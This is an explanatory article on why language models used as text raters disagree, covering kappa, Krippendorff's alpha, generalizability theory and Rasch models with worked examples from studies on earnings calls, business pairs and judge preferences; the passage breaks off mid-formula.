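# Disagreement between language models as a sign of an ill-defined construct or rubric

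## Language models as raters, and how their agreement is measured

Researchers, companies and AI developers use large language models to label or score texts according to written instructions. Trained people, called coders or annotators, used to do this work, and good practice required checking that two of them, working independently, gave the same text the same label. Different models often label the same text differently. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked six models, in the same words, to pick one of the same two business descriptions. Gemini-2.0-Flash picked business A in every run, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet picked B in 85% of its runs.

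Models may disagree about which business is better because one of them favours whichever option comes first or a certain kind of business. The descriptions may also give too little information to choose, or the instructions may not define what makes one business better than another. The first problem calls for a different model, the second for different descriptions, and the third for a rewritten question.

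A construct is the concept a study wants to measure, such as political risk in a company's report or emotive rhetoric in a speech. The rubric, or codebook, is the written set of definitions and rules for turning a text into a label or score. A rater is any person or model that applies the rubric, and an item is a text or pair of texts to be rated. Reliability is the degree to which a measuring procedure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater applies it. Validity is the degree to which the measure captures the intended construct. A construct or rubric is ill-defined when two careful raters can follow the instructions and still defend different labels. Camuffo and colleagues treat a model as a coder that only applies the standard set by the researcher's codebook.

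Validity is hard to show without reliability, though reliability does not guarantee it. Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that when raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. They compare raters to witnesses, who leave others unable to tell what happened when they contradict one another, and who may share a prejudice even when they agree. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) compared 46 models with human experts on 150 synthetic interviews about unmet needs in a refugee camp. Several models were about as reliable as experienced coders, but Marston and colleagues warn that a model can reach the experts' label by relying on a keyword, without capturing what the speaker meant.

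### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters agree. Its weakness is that raters agree partly by luck. Two people who flip coins to choose between two labels will agree on half the items, and with three equally likely labels they will agree on a third. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If Ao is the observed share of agreement and Ae the share that chance alone would produce, then

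κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and the numerator is how much of it the raters reached. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative number. Kappa calculates Ae from how often each rater gives each label. For example, if one rater says yes to 30% of items and the other to 40%, both would be expected to say yes to 12% by chance.

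Suppose two models read 100 company reports and answer yes or no to the question whether each one discusses political risk.

| | Model 2: yes | Model 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Model 1: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The models agree on 90 reports, so Ao is 0.90. Each model labels a tenth of the reports yes, so by chance both would label 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of them yes and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of them no. Ae is therefore 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

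The rarity of the yes label does most of the damage. Had the models agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes and split on the same number of reports, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Artstein and Poesio explain the drop with a little algebra. Let δ be the share of items that both raters give the rare label, and ε half the share on which they split. If both raters use the rare label equally often,

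κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − δ − ε)

When δ and ε are small, the second fraction is close to zero, leaving roughly the proportion of one rater's yeses that the other rater shares. In the example, that is 5 out of 10, minus about 0.06. The 85 easy noes have little effect on the result.

Some researchers see this as a defect. Marston and colleagues mention a proposal to use another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, when categories are unbalanced, because kappa can then look low even where raters agree. Artstein and Poesio defend the low number on the grounds that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. Two raters who each said yes at random to a tenth of the reports would agree 82% of the time. Their argument seems the better one for judging a rubric. The models agree on only five of the 15 reports that drew a yes from at least one of them, which is poor agreement on a definition of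 political risk even though they agree on the other 85. These counts are small, so the result should be read with caution. If both models had said yes to two of the ten disputed reports, kappa would have been 0.59.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Its general form, which Krippendorff (2011) sets out in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, is

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if the labels were unrelated to the items. Alpha estimates De from the pooled labels of all raters. In the example, 20 of the 200 labels are yes, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45, compared with 0.44 for kappa.

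Alpha has the advantage that it can be used with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can count a near miss on an ordered scale as less serious than a wide one. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, five people judged how 40 newspaper articles rated a political challenger's chances, on a scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the scale into account and 0.48 when it counted every mismatch alike, because most of the disagreements were one step apart. Readers therefore need to know which version was used to interpret an alpha for 0-to-3 scores.

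Kappa and alpha also differ when one rater labels more reports yes than the other. Suppose the first model labels all ten disputed reports yes and the second labels them all no, so that the first has 15 yes labels in total and the second has 5. Raw agreement is still 90%. Alpha is still 0.45, since the pooled labels have not changed, but kappa rises slightly, to 0.46. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa for rising when the disagreement is systematic, since systematic disagreement is itself a sign of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio reply that kappa measures chance agreement between these two particular raters and alpha between any two, and that the gap is small in practice. They too recommend alpha or its relatives for assessing reliability. However, neither coefficient shows whether the disputed yes labels are split evenly between the models or come mostly from one of them.

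### The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.80

By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or higher indicates good reliability, and an alpha from 0.67 up to 0.80 allows tentative conclusions. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, repeats Krippendorff's current version of the rule, which says that researchers should not accept data with an alpha below 0.667 and should, in most cases, treat a code as reliable from 0.800.

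These figures have little evidence behind them. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a remark in a 1980 book by Krippendorff. He observed that when content analysts correlated two hand-coded variables, the correlations tended to be insignificant if reliability was below 0.8. He assumed that coders' errors were random. Carletta had brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, assuming that kappa and alpha were similar enough to share it. Artstein and Poesio, who describe the choice of an adequate level as "little more than a black art", add that Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 boundary very cautiously and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers generally accept values above 0.4, so the two models in the example would meet the usual standard in medicine but not in content analysis.

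Reidsma and Carletta argue that no single cut-off for kappa can work. They simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, added coding errors, and trained a neural network on the result. Where the errors were random, the network recovered the true pattern even from data with a low kappa. Where the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned the overuse too, and because the test data contained the same fault, its accuracy looked better than it was. When the underlying pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. The simulation was simple, with one feature and five labels, and it concerned training data for classifiers. But the problem applies to any use of a rubric, because kappa measures the amount of disagreement and not whether it is random or systematic. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, make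 the same criticism of current work with language models, where a single score combines a model's mistakes with the ambiguity of the task.

Sampling error also makes it harder to judge whether agreement is high enough. Showing that agreement is better than chance does not help, because almost any usable rubric achieves that. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend estimating the probability that the true value falls below the chosen minimum. In their newspaper example, resampling the judgments put that probability at about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80, so whether the same labels are accepted depends entirely on which conventional minimum the researcher adopts.

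### Rater, item or rubric

These coefficients come from content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, speeches and other messages, which also supplied a way to interpret them. Hayes and Krippendorff describe a test of reproducibility as a test of whether the coding instructions lead different people to produce the same data. Coders are supposed to be interchangeable, so disagreement between them suggests a problem with the codebook. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff names ambiguous or inappropriate instructions as one cause of poor replicability, alongside coders' unequal qualifications and unusual prejudices.

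This reading holds only if coders work independently and have nothing to go on except the written instructions. Krippendorff warns that choosing coders who know each other well, or training them thoroughly without documenting it, gives a deceptively high score. Querying models separately keeps one model's answers from influencing another's. But models from one developer share much of their training, which seems similar to the undocumented training that Krippendorff wants to exclude.

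When coders kept disagreeing about some kind of case, the usual remedy was to write another rule for it. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that this was often a mistake. They had asked online crowd workers to label the medical relation between two marked terms in a sentence. One sentence reported that patients with severe kidney failure who were given gadolinium agents showed signs of a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some workers labelled the relation "side effect" and others "cause". By definition, a cause is sufficient to bring the condition about, while a side effect is only a possibility. Medical prose seldom marks this distinction, and most experts could not tell which relation the sentence expressed.

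In another case, workers disagreed because the sentence left readers to infer that antibiotics treat typhus. It said that with antibiotics in short supply during World War II, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Some disagreement also came from workers who did the task badly. Aroyo and Welty therefore traced disagreement to the rater, the item and the annotation scheme. They matched these to the "triangle of reference", a 1923 model of meaning that links an interpreter, a sign and the thing the sign refers to.

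Aroyo and Welty scored workers, sentences and relations separately. A worker's score compares that worker's labels with those of the rest of the crowd. A sentence's clarity is 1 when everyone chooses the same relation and falls as the votes spread across relations. A relation's ambiguity reflects how often another relation is chosen for the same sentences. Before scoring the workers, Aroyo and Welty removed the least clear sentences so that workers who had been given many of them would not score worse. In their experiments, the pattern of votes stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence, so three or six models, some of them from the same developer, give a much coarser picture.

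In Aroyo and Welty's experience, more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels. For example, a 2002 annotation manual told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counts as placing her in the capital. Raters who follow the rule will agree on a label that contradicts a plain reading of the sentence. Aroyo and Welty also hold that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but their division of the causes of disagreement does not depend on that claim.

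Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works, identify much the same three sources of disagreement, which they call annotator, data and task factors. They add that these sources interact. Unclear instructions can make an otherwise steady annotator inconsistent, and annotators from different backgrounds can interpret an ambiguous sentence differently. An apparent fault in the rater may therefore come from the rubric.

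### When the advice for models conflicts

Camuffo and colleagues applied this idea to language models in a January 2026 protocol for research on business strategy. They write that researchers should assume that models differ in what they reward, much as one human examiner marks generously for style and another for evidence. They treat persistent disagreement between models as a signal to revisit the construct or the rubric. When agreement is low (a kappa below 0.6 in their protocol), researchers should use reliability-aware aggregation methods such as Dawid–Skene, which estimate how error-prone each rater is and weight its labels accordingly.

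Each recommendation is sensible alone, but they are based on different explanations of why models disagree. The two models with a kappa of 0.44 meet the condition for aggregation and, if their disagreement persists, also the condition for revising the rubric.

Two models may keep disagreeing because one of them is biased, even when the rubric is sound. For example, one model's training may lead it to count any mention of an election as political risk, and the disagreement may survive every rewording of the rubric. A researcher who blames the rubric will then keep adding rules to a definition that didn't need them. Xu, Liu and colleagues note that content analysts class both codebook ambiguity and a coder's stable biases as systematic disagreement, in contrast to momentary lapses. Persistent disagreement can therefore rule out a lapse, but it doesn't show whether the cause is an ambiguous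 rubric or a biased model.

Now suppose that both models are careful, but the rubric doesn't specify whether a passing mention of an election is enough. The right response is to rewrite the rule rather than aggregate the labels. The Dawid–Skene method assumes that every text has one true label, and Xu and Jurgens observe that aggregation models of this type attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items. The method would return a single label for each disputed report, and an analyst who saw only those labels would not learn that the rubric had a gap.

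The protocol's order of work partly eases the conflict. Camuffo and colleagues want researchers to fix the construct, write concrete examples for every point on the rating scale, and choose the aggregation rule before the full labelling run. Researchers would then make revisions during the pilot and aggregate labels during the full run. Kappa does not show whether the disagreement remaining at the end of a pilot calls for another revision or comes from the models, so researchers must still judge that themselves.

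Other evidence can help show why models disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models disagree far more about texts that people also disagree about, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a way of turning disputed cases into questions for experts about gaps in a codebook. For the ten disputed reports, it would help to know whether each model repeats its own labels on a second run, whether one model labels more reports "yes" overall, whether human readers disagree about the same ten, and whether adding a sentence about passing mentions to the rubric makes the two models agree.

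## Separating noise, leniency and conflict over particular items

Quite different patterns of disagreement can produce the same agreement score. Suppose three models score four company reports for political risk on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Report | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

Models 2 and 3 each differ from Model 1 by two points on every report. Model 2 is more lenient than Model 1, giving every report a higher score, but it ranks the reports in the same order. Subtracting two points from each of its scores would remove the disagreement. Model 3 has the same average as Model 1 but reverses the order of reports 1 and 2 and of reports 3 and 4, so no adjustment of its scale would make the two models agree. The table doesn't show whether Model 3 would give these scores again. If its next run produced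 2, 4, 6 and 8, the conflict would have been noise.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by rerunning the same model with the same prompt, then changing only the prompt's wording, then changing only the model.

### Repeating, rewording and switching models

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two responses to a task was better. Each model answered 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's answers went against its majority verdict. These flips were concentrated in about half of the tasks, averaging 2.9% on 14 of them and 23.6% on the other 15. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its words, to zero reduced the flips to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Not all of the flips in the main experiment were random, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the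 two responses between runs, and a model that tended to pick whichever response came first would also have flipped.

Yagubyan compares 86% consistency within a model with 76% agreement between the two models, but the ten-point gap doesn't measure how much disagreement a second model adds. The 86% is the share of single runs that match the model's own majority verdict. The 76% is the share of tasks, 22 out of 29, on which the two models' majority verdicts match. Two single runs of one model would match only about 79% of the time at the flip rates above, because either run can stray from the majority. Majority verdicts average out most of this noise. Still, the models disagreed on seven tasks even after 50 runs each. On three of these, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, which looks more like a difference in standards than like chance.

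Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared how much scores vary when one model repeats its scoring with how much they vary between models. They had GPT-4o Mini score 200 outputs ten times on measures such as whether an answer is faithful to its source. The standard deviation of its scores for the same output averaged between 0.043 and 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. When GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 scored the same outputs, the standard deviation across the three models averaged between 0.100 and 0.221. They describe the variance between models as two to four times larger, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations, and the variance is about 5 to 17 times larger. They repeated the scoring only with GPT-4o Mini, so the comparison assumes that the other two models score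 about as consistently.

They also checked whether the models differed only in leniency. If so, Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the scores themselves, would be low, while the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, would be high. For faithfulness, alpha was 0.51 and the average Spearman correlation was 0.55, and the two were similarly close on every other measure. The models did differ in leniency, with Mistral-Large-3 giving an average faithfulness score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823, but they also ranked the outputs differently.

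Noise can also make up a larger share of the variance than this. When Yagubyan's two models scored each response separately from 1 to 10, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from repeated runs on the same response. Yagubyan had chosen strong responses, with average scores above 9, so they differed little in quality. The share of variance due to noise depends on how much the items differ as well as how consistently the model scores each one.

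Repeating a prompt word for word can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot in which a model scored 20 responses twice and gave each the same score both times. The reliability coefficient was a perfect 1.000, and would have been however bad the scores were. Such repeats measure only sampling randomness. In a simulation where a model's scores never changed under a fixed wording, scoring each response under three wordings still revealed the variation due to wording.

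In Yagubyan's study, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (ten tasks for each of two models). Some of those changes may be noise, since a majority of 20 runs is unstable when a model is nearly evenly split. Camuffo and colleagues tested five wordings of a question asking which of two businesses was more likely to succeed. Moving the phrase "from your viewpoint as an investor" to the end of the question shifted the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other wordings. Replacing "likely to succeed" with "probable to succeed" changed them by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

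*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, points out that the effect of a prompt's wording on a model's ratings recurs every time that wording is used. More runs will not average this effect out, and a researcher who uses a single prompt will mistake it for the model's judgment of the text. The protocol of Camuffo and colleagues therefore typically calls for three to five paraphrases of the prompt, with five to 20 runs of each, and up to three model families.

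### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, turns these comparisons into shares of variance. It asks how far a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable, such as a different model or prompt. In the simplest design, every model scores every item once, and each score is the sum of four parts:

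score = mean + item + rater + residual

The mean is the average of all scores. The item part is how far a text lies above or below that average in the view of all the models together. The rater part is how far a model's scores lie above or below average across all texts, and the residual is whatever is left. If the parts vary independently, the variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(residual)

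A two-way analysis of variance gives the estimates. With k models and n items, and with MS standing for the mean square of each source of variation,

σ²(residual) = MS(residual)

σ²(item) = [MS(item) − MS(residual)] / k

σ²(rater) = [MS(rater) − MS(residual)] / n

The subtraction is necessary because residuals that don't cancel out also slightly shift the average score of a text or a model. For Models 1 and 2 in the table above, the item component is 77% of the variance, the rater component 23% and the residual zero. For Models 1 and 3, the item component is 60%, the residual 40% and the rater component zero, rounded up from a slightly negative estimate. The two-point gap found in both pairs is therefore part of the rater component in the first pair and part of the residual in the second.

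The residual still combines noise with the rater-by-item component, which arises when a particular model consistently scores a particular text higher or lower than its general leniency would predict. No calculation can separate the two when each model scores each text only once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor", and it therefore ran each model three times. Adding more conditions does not solve the problem. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses people with models, prompt templates, formats and views, which gives 31 separate effects, but it has only one observation for each combination, so the most complex interaction still includes random error.

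Two coefficients summarize what the components mean for the average score of k models. G measures how reliably the average ranks the items, and Phi (Φ) measures how reliable its actual level is:

G = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(residual) / k]

Φ = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater) / k + σ²(residual) / k]

G and Phi both run from 0 to 1. G leaves out the rater component because a lenient model that scores every text raises all the scores equally and does not change the texts' order. Phi includes it because leniency matters when someone applies a fixed cut-off, such as treating every report above 0.5 as risky, or compares the scores with those from a study that used other models.

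### Seven models on 1,946 earnings calls

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, applied this method to 1,946 earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024, using only the part of each call in which executives took questions. Seven models from seven developers scored the executives' answers to analysts on thirteen measures, including sentiment, uncertainty, political risk and integrity. All the models received the same definitions, scales and instructions, and each scored every transcript once per measure at a temperature of zero.

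On average, the item component accounted for 34.4% of the variance, the rater component for 33.4% and the residual for 32.2%, so only about a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between calls that the models agreed on. These shares differed widely between measures.

| Measure | Item | Rater | Residual | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% | 0.970 | 0.952 |
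| Political risk (five models) | 47.9% | 4.9% | 47.2% | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Uncertainty | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% | 0.896 | 0.648 |
| Integrity | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% | 0.760 | 0.508 |
| Average of all thirteen | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 0.836 | 0.720 |

Integrity shows how the coefficients work. Averaging seven models divides the residual by seven, from 28.4 to about 4.1, so

G = 12.8 / (12.8 + 4.1) = 0.76

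The same averaging reduces the rater component from 58.8 to 8.4, so

Φ = 12.8 / (12.8 + 8.4 + 4.1) = 0.51

The average of seven models therefore ranks calls by integrity fairly well, but the average score itself depends heavily on which seven models are used. A single model does much worse, with a G of 0.31 and a Φ of 0.13. If the shares of variance stayed the same, it would take nine models to raise G to 0.80 and 28 to raise Φ to 0.80. For sentiment, two models would be enough for both.

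Uncertainty has an even larger rater component than integrity but a small residual. The models broadly agree about which calls express more uncertainty but disagree about how much uncertainty deserves a given score. For political risk, they differ little in leniency, and the residual is almost as large as the item component. However, Boustanifar and Mansouri left two of the seven models out of the political risk result. Those models, from Anthropic and Alibaba, had given a score of exactly 0.00 to more than 99% of the calls, in line with an instruction to do so when a text made no explicit reference to political risk. The other five found some political risk in 12% to 42% of the same calls. Excluding the two models was reasonable because scores that hardly vary cannot rank calls, but it also removed the two strictest raters from the 4.9%.

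A low item share can mean that the texts barely differ, so it does not by itself show that a construct is badly defined. Executives of large companies may give few signs of integrity or its absence when they answer analysts' questions, in which case even careful raters would find little difference between the texts. The same models and definition might produce a much larger item share on a collection that included fraud cases.

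The rater component is also less precise than its decimal place suggests, because it is estimated from only seven models, however many calls they score. If models' levels follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval around a variance estimated from seven of them runs from about 0.4 to nearly five times the estimate. Φ also assumes that the seven models are a sample from a wider population. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* notes that a researcher may instead treat the models as fixed. A researcher who uses the same seven models throughout a study, and compares only scores within it, can ignore most of the gap between G and Φ.

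Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether the models disagreed mainly where they were unsure, or because some had been trained on text about a company's later results. Each model rated its confidence in every score. Low confidence does not seem to be the main reason, because the average rank correlation between two models fell from 0.52 to 0.48 when both were at or above their usual confidence. Models with more distant training cut-off dates agreed no less than models with similar ones, which is evidence against the second explanation. They conclude that much of the disagreement is specific to the models, partly because it did not predict disagreement among analysts and investors. With only one score per model for each call, they cannot say how much of the residual is noise.

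They chose the seven models in November 2025, favouring inexpensive ones of the kind researchers use on large collections. In September 2026 they rescored 250 of the calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google. The rank correlation between the two developers' models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment and from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers answered. It rose most, from 0.37 to 0.61, for a measure that required counting words, which the older models had done badly. These correlations compare only rankings, so they do not show whether the newer models have become more alike in leniency. Two developers and three measures are also too few to estimate how the shares of variance have changed in general.

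### Six models and one pair of businesses

Disagreement appears to be much deeper in the experiment where Gemini-2.0-Flash always picked business A and Claude-3.5-Sonnet mostly picked business B. Each of six models made 20 choices. Camuffo and colleagues report average raw agreement of 58.7% between pairs of models and an average kappa of 0.026, which they describe as barely distinguishable from chance.

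Their Appendix B refers to "20 binary comparisons" but prints only one pair of businesses, an online boutique for eco-friendly children's clothes and a maker of sustainable clothing for millennials. According to the appendix, these descriptions stayed the same while the prompts, instructions and models varied, so the 20 choices are 20 answers to the same question.

Kappa can't be interpreted in the usual way here, because its correction for chance assumes ratings of several different items. With only one item, nothing links one model's seventh answer to another model's seventh answer. If the runs are independent, the expected agreement equals the chance agreement, so kappa will be close to zero however often each model picks each business. For example, two copies of the same model that each pick A in 85% of runs would agree about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Chance agreement would also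 be 74.5%, so kappa would be zero.

The published figures fit this explanation. The six models picked A in 100%, 85%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 15% of their runs. Independent answers with those frequencies would produce average raw agreement of about 58%, very close to the reported 58.7%. The two Google models have a kappa of 0.000 despite 75% agreement because one of them always picked A, which makes observed and chance agreement equal. The two OpenAI models have a kappa of 0.608, but each picked B only three times, and two of those picks coincided. That much overlap would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so one such result among 15 pairs of models is unsurprising.

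A low kappa on identical texts does not show that models would agree poorly on varied ones, because even a model compared with itself would get a kappa near zero on this test. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that kappa strictly applies to distinct items, but they defend it as a conservative test, arguing that models that agree poorly about identical texts should agree no better about a varied collection. The earnings-call results for sentiment show that models can agree closely on varied texts.

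The choices are more useful for comparing variation within models to variation between them. Based on the same percentages, two runs of the same model agree about 75% of the time on average, while runs of two different models agree about 58% of the time. Most of that gap comes from Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Without it, runs of different models agree about 74% of the time, so the other five models disagree with one another only slightly more than each disagrees with itself between runs.

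The experiment used only one pair of texts, so it cannot show why Claude-3.5-Sonnet chose differently from the other models. The model might have a general tendency to pick whichever option is labelled B, or it might favor the millennial clothing business in particular. Distinguishing these explanations would take many pairs, with the order reversed in half of the runs.

### Severity and consistency

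Item response models, which come from educational testing, offer another way to describe raters. They estimate how likely a rater is to give each score to a text with a certain amount of the quality being measured. In the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits to ratings of summaries, the chance of a higher score depends on the difference between the summary's quality and the rater's severity:

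log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = quality − severity − difficulty of the dimension − threshold

The threshold reflects how hard it is to move from score c to the next one. Severity plays much the same role here as the rater part in the variance model, with the sign reversed. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), this basic version assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which may be unrealistic, and generalized versions relax the assumption. For a yes-or-no label, a simple generalized version is

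P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−consistency × (quality − severity)])

A rater with a consistency of 1 and a severity of 0 answers yes 27% of the time for a weak text (quality −1) and 73% of the time for a strong one (quality 1). Raising the severity to 1 lowers these figures to 12% and 50%, but the rater still distinguishes clearly between the texts. If the severity stays at 0 and the consistency drops to 0.3, the figures are 43% and 57%. The rater then barely distinguishes between the texts, although it still answers yes 50% of the time on average.

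Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a related statistical model to study the effect of prompt wording. For each of seven language models, they estimate consistency and thresholds separately for the original prompt and for versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. These estimates describe prompts and do not compare the models' severity. One of their measures is how much the relation between scores and estimated quality changes with the wording, and values below 0.1 count as acceptable. When the models rated the fluency of summaries, this measure was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models produced reliable estimates of quality (0.90 and 0.89), so GPT-4o-mini's problem was sensitivity to wording.

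All seven models had low reliability, between 0.34 and 0.53, when judging whether chatbot replies were understandable. This suggests a problem with the question or the texts, though it does not show which. The question allowed only yes-or-no answers, which convey little information, and most of the replies may have been easy to understand.

Low consistency also has more than one possible cause. These models place all texts on a single scale of quality, so a rater that applies its own standard and repeats its scores exactly can appear inconsistent because it ranks the texts differently from the other raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the Rasch approach to hate speech ratings, treats poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, rather than a reason to adjust the model.

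### What the components leave open

A large rater component usually indicates that the models are calibrated differently. Their scores reflect much the same differences between texts, but some models score higher overall. A researcher who needs only rankings can subtract each model's average score. Vague definitions of the points on a scale can contribute to the problem, since each model then has to set its own level of strictness.

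A large rater-by-item component is harder to interpret, even after repeats and paraphrases have ruled out noise and wording. Suppose one model gives its highest political-risk scores to reports that discuss elections, and another gives them to reports that discuss tariffs. Even if the rubric is clear, each model's scores may reflect its own reward profile, a stable pattern in the qualities it favours when judging. But a rubric with no instructions for weighing the two topics can produce the same scores, and running the models more times would not show which explanation is correct.

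## Models that give different weight to the same qualities

Two models that disagree about whether elections or tariffs make a report riskier may detect the same things in every report but give them different weight. To test this, a researcher must record what each model detects separately from its final choice.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected such records in *JudgeProfile*. They call what a model notices "perception" and the importance it gives to each quality "prioritization". They took 50,013 pairs of responses to the same query from 17 public datasets of conversations, summaries and other tasks. Each of 21 models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, picked the better response in each pair. In separate calls, it compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy, humour and hedging. The researchers asked every attribute question twice,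 with the responses in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

### Similar readings and different winners

Cao and colleagues counted a model's judgment of an attribute only if the model named the same response in both presentation orders. They left two small models out of the main comparison because those models picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time. Pairs of the remaining 19 models agreed on 91.9% of the attributes that both had judged consistently when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners.

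One query asked for the best home workout routine. Response A said that it depends on a person's weight, fitness and training history, and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer. Response B listed six exercises. All 19 models found B more specific, and the 18 that judged insightfulness consistently all found A more insightful. Overall, eight of the 19 models preferred A and 11 preferred B.

People can disagree in the same way. Seven people compared 23 of the pairs. For two answers to a question about choosing a stand mixer, they all agreed on the three attributes that Cao and colleagues asked about but split evenly on which answer was better. On the 21 pairs that had divided the models, people agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attributes. Cao and colleagues picked these pairs to make the differences easy to inspect, so the figures show that the pattern occurs in people but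 not how common it is.

The 85.9% depends heavily on the filter for consistent readings. When two models chose different winners, both had a consistent reading for only 22% of the attributes. If only the first reading of each attribute counts, agreement falls to 69.5%. On a matched set of pairs, again counting only first readings, the models agreed about attributes 76.5% of the time and about winners 76.7%. With the filter, the figures were 90.7% and 77.1%, but the choices of winner were not filtered this way because each model made them only once. If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, the gap reverses, with an average kappa of 0.49 for winners and 0.43 for attributes. The models therefore often disagree about whether two responses differ in some quality, though when both see a clear difference, they usually see the same one.

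Agreement was also lower for some of the attributes that matter most. These figures include all 21 models.

| Attribute | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement when winners differ |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 88.1% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 83.0% | 64.2% |
| Strategy quality | 87.3% | 68.4% |
| Harmfulness | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Verbosity | 93.2% | 92.5% |

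Part of the drop for correctness and accuracy comes from how the pairs in the second column were selected. If correctness strongly influences the choice of winner, two models that pick different winners will often have disagreed about correctness. That also means many of the split decisions are disputes about fact, which new weights would not resolve. In some of these disputes, one of the models is wrong. A model may also rate a response as more accurate because it already prefers that response.

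*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that models perceive texts in mostly the same way. It compared several models' scores on the same criteria with those of a reference model. The median rank correlation for a single criterion ranged from 0.16 to 0.59, depending on the model and the dataset, and was higher for more capable models. But the criteria together predicted preferences about equally well whichever model scored them. Models may therefore pick up much the same information from a text but report it under different criteria.

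### Estimating a model's weights

Cao and colleagues estimated each model's priorities from its own choices. They used a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of attribute readings into a probability:

P(model picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)])

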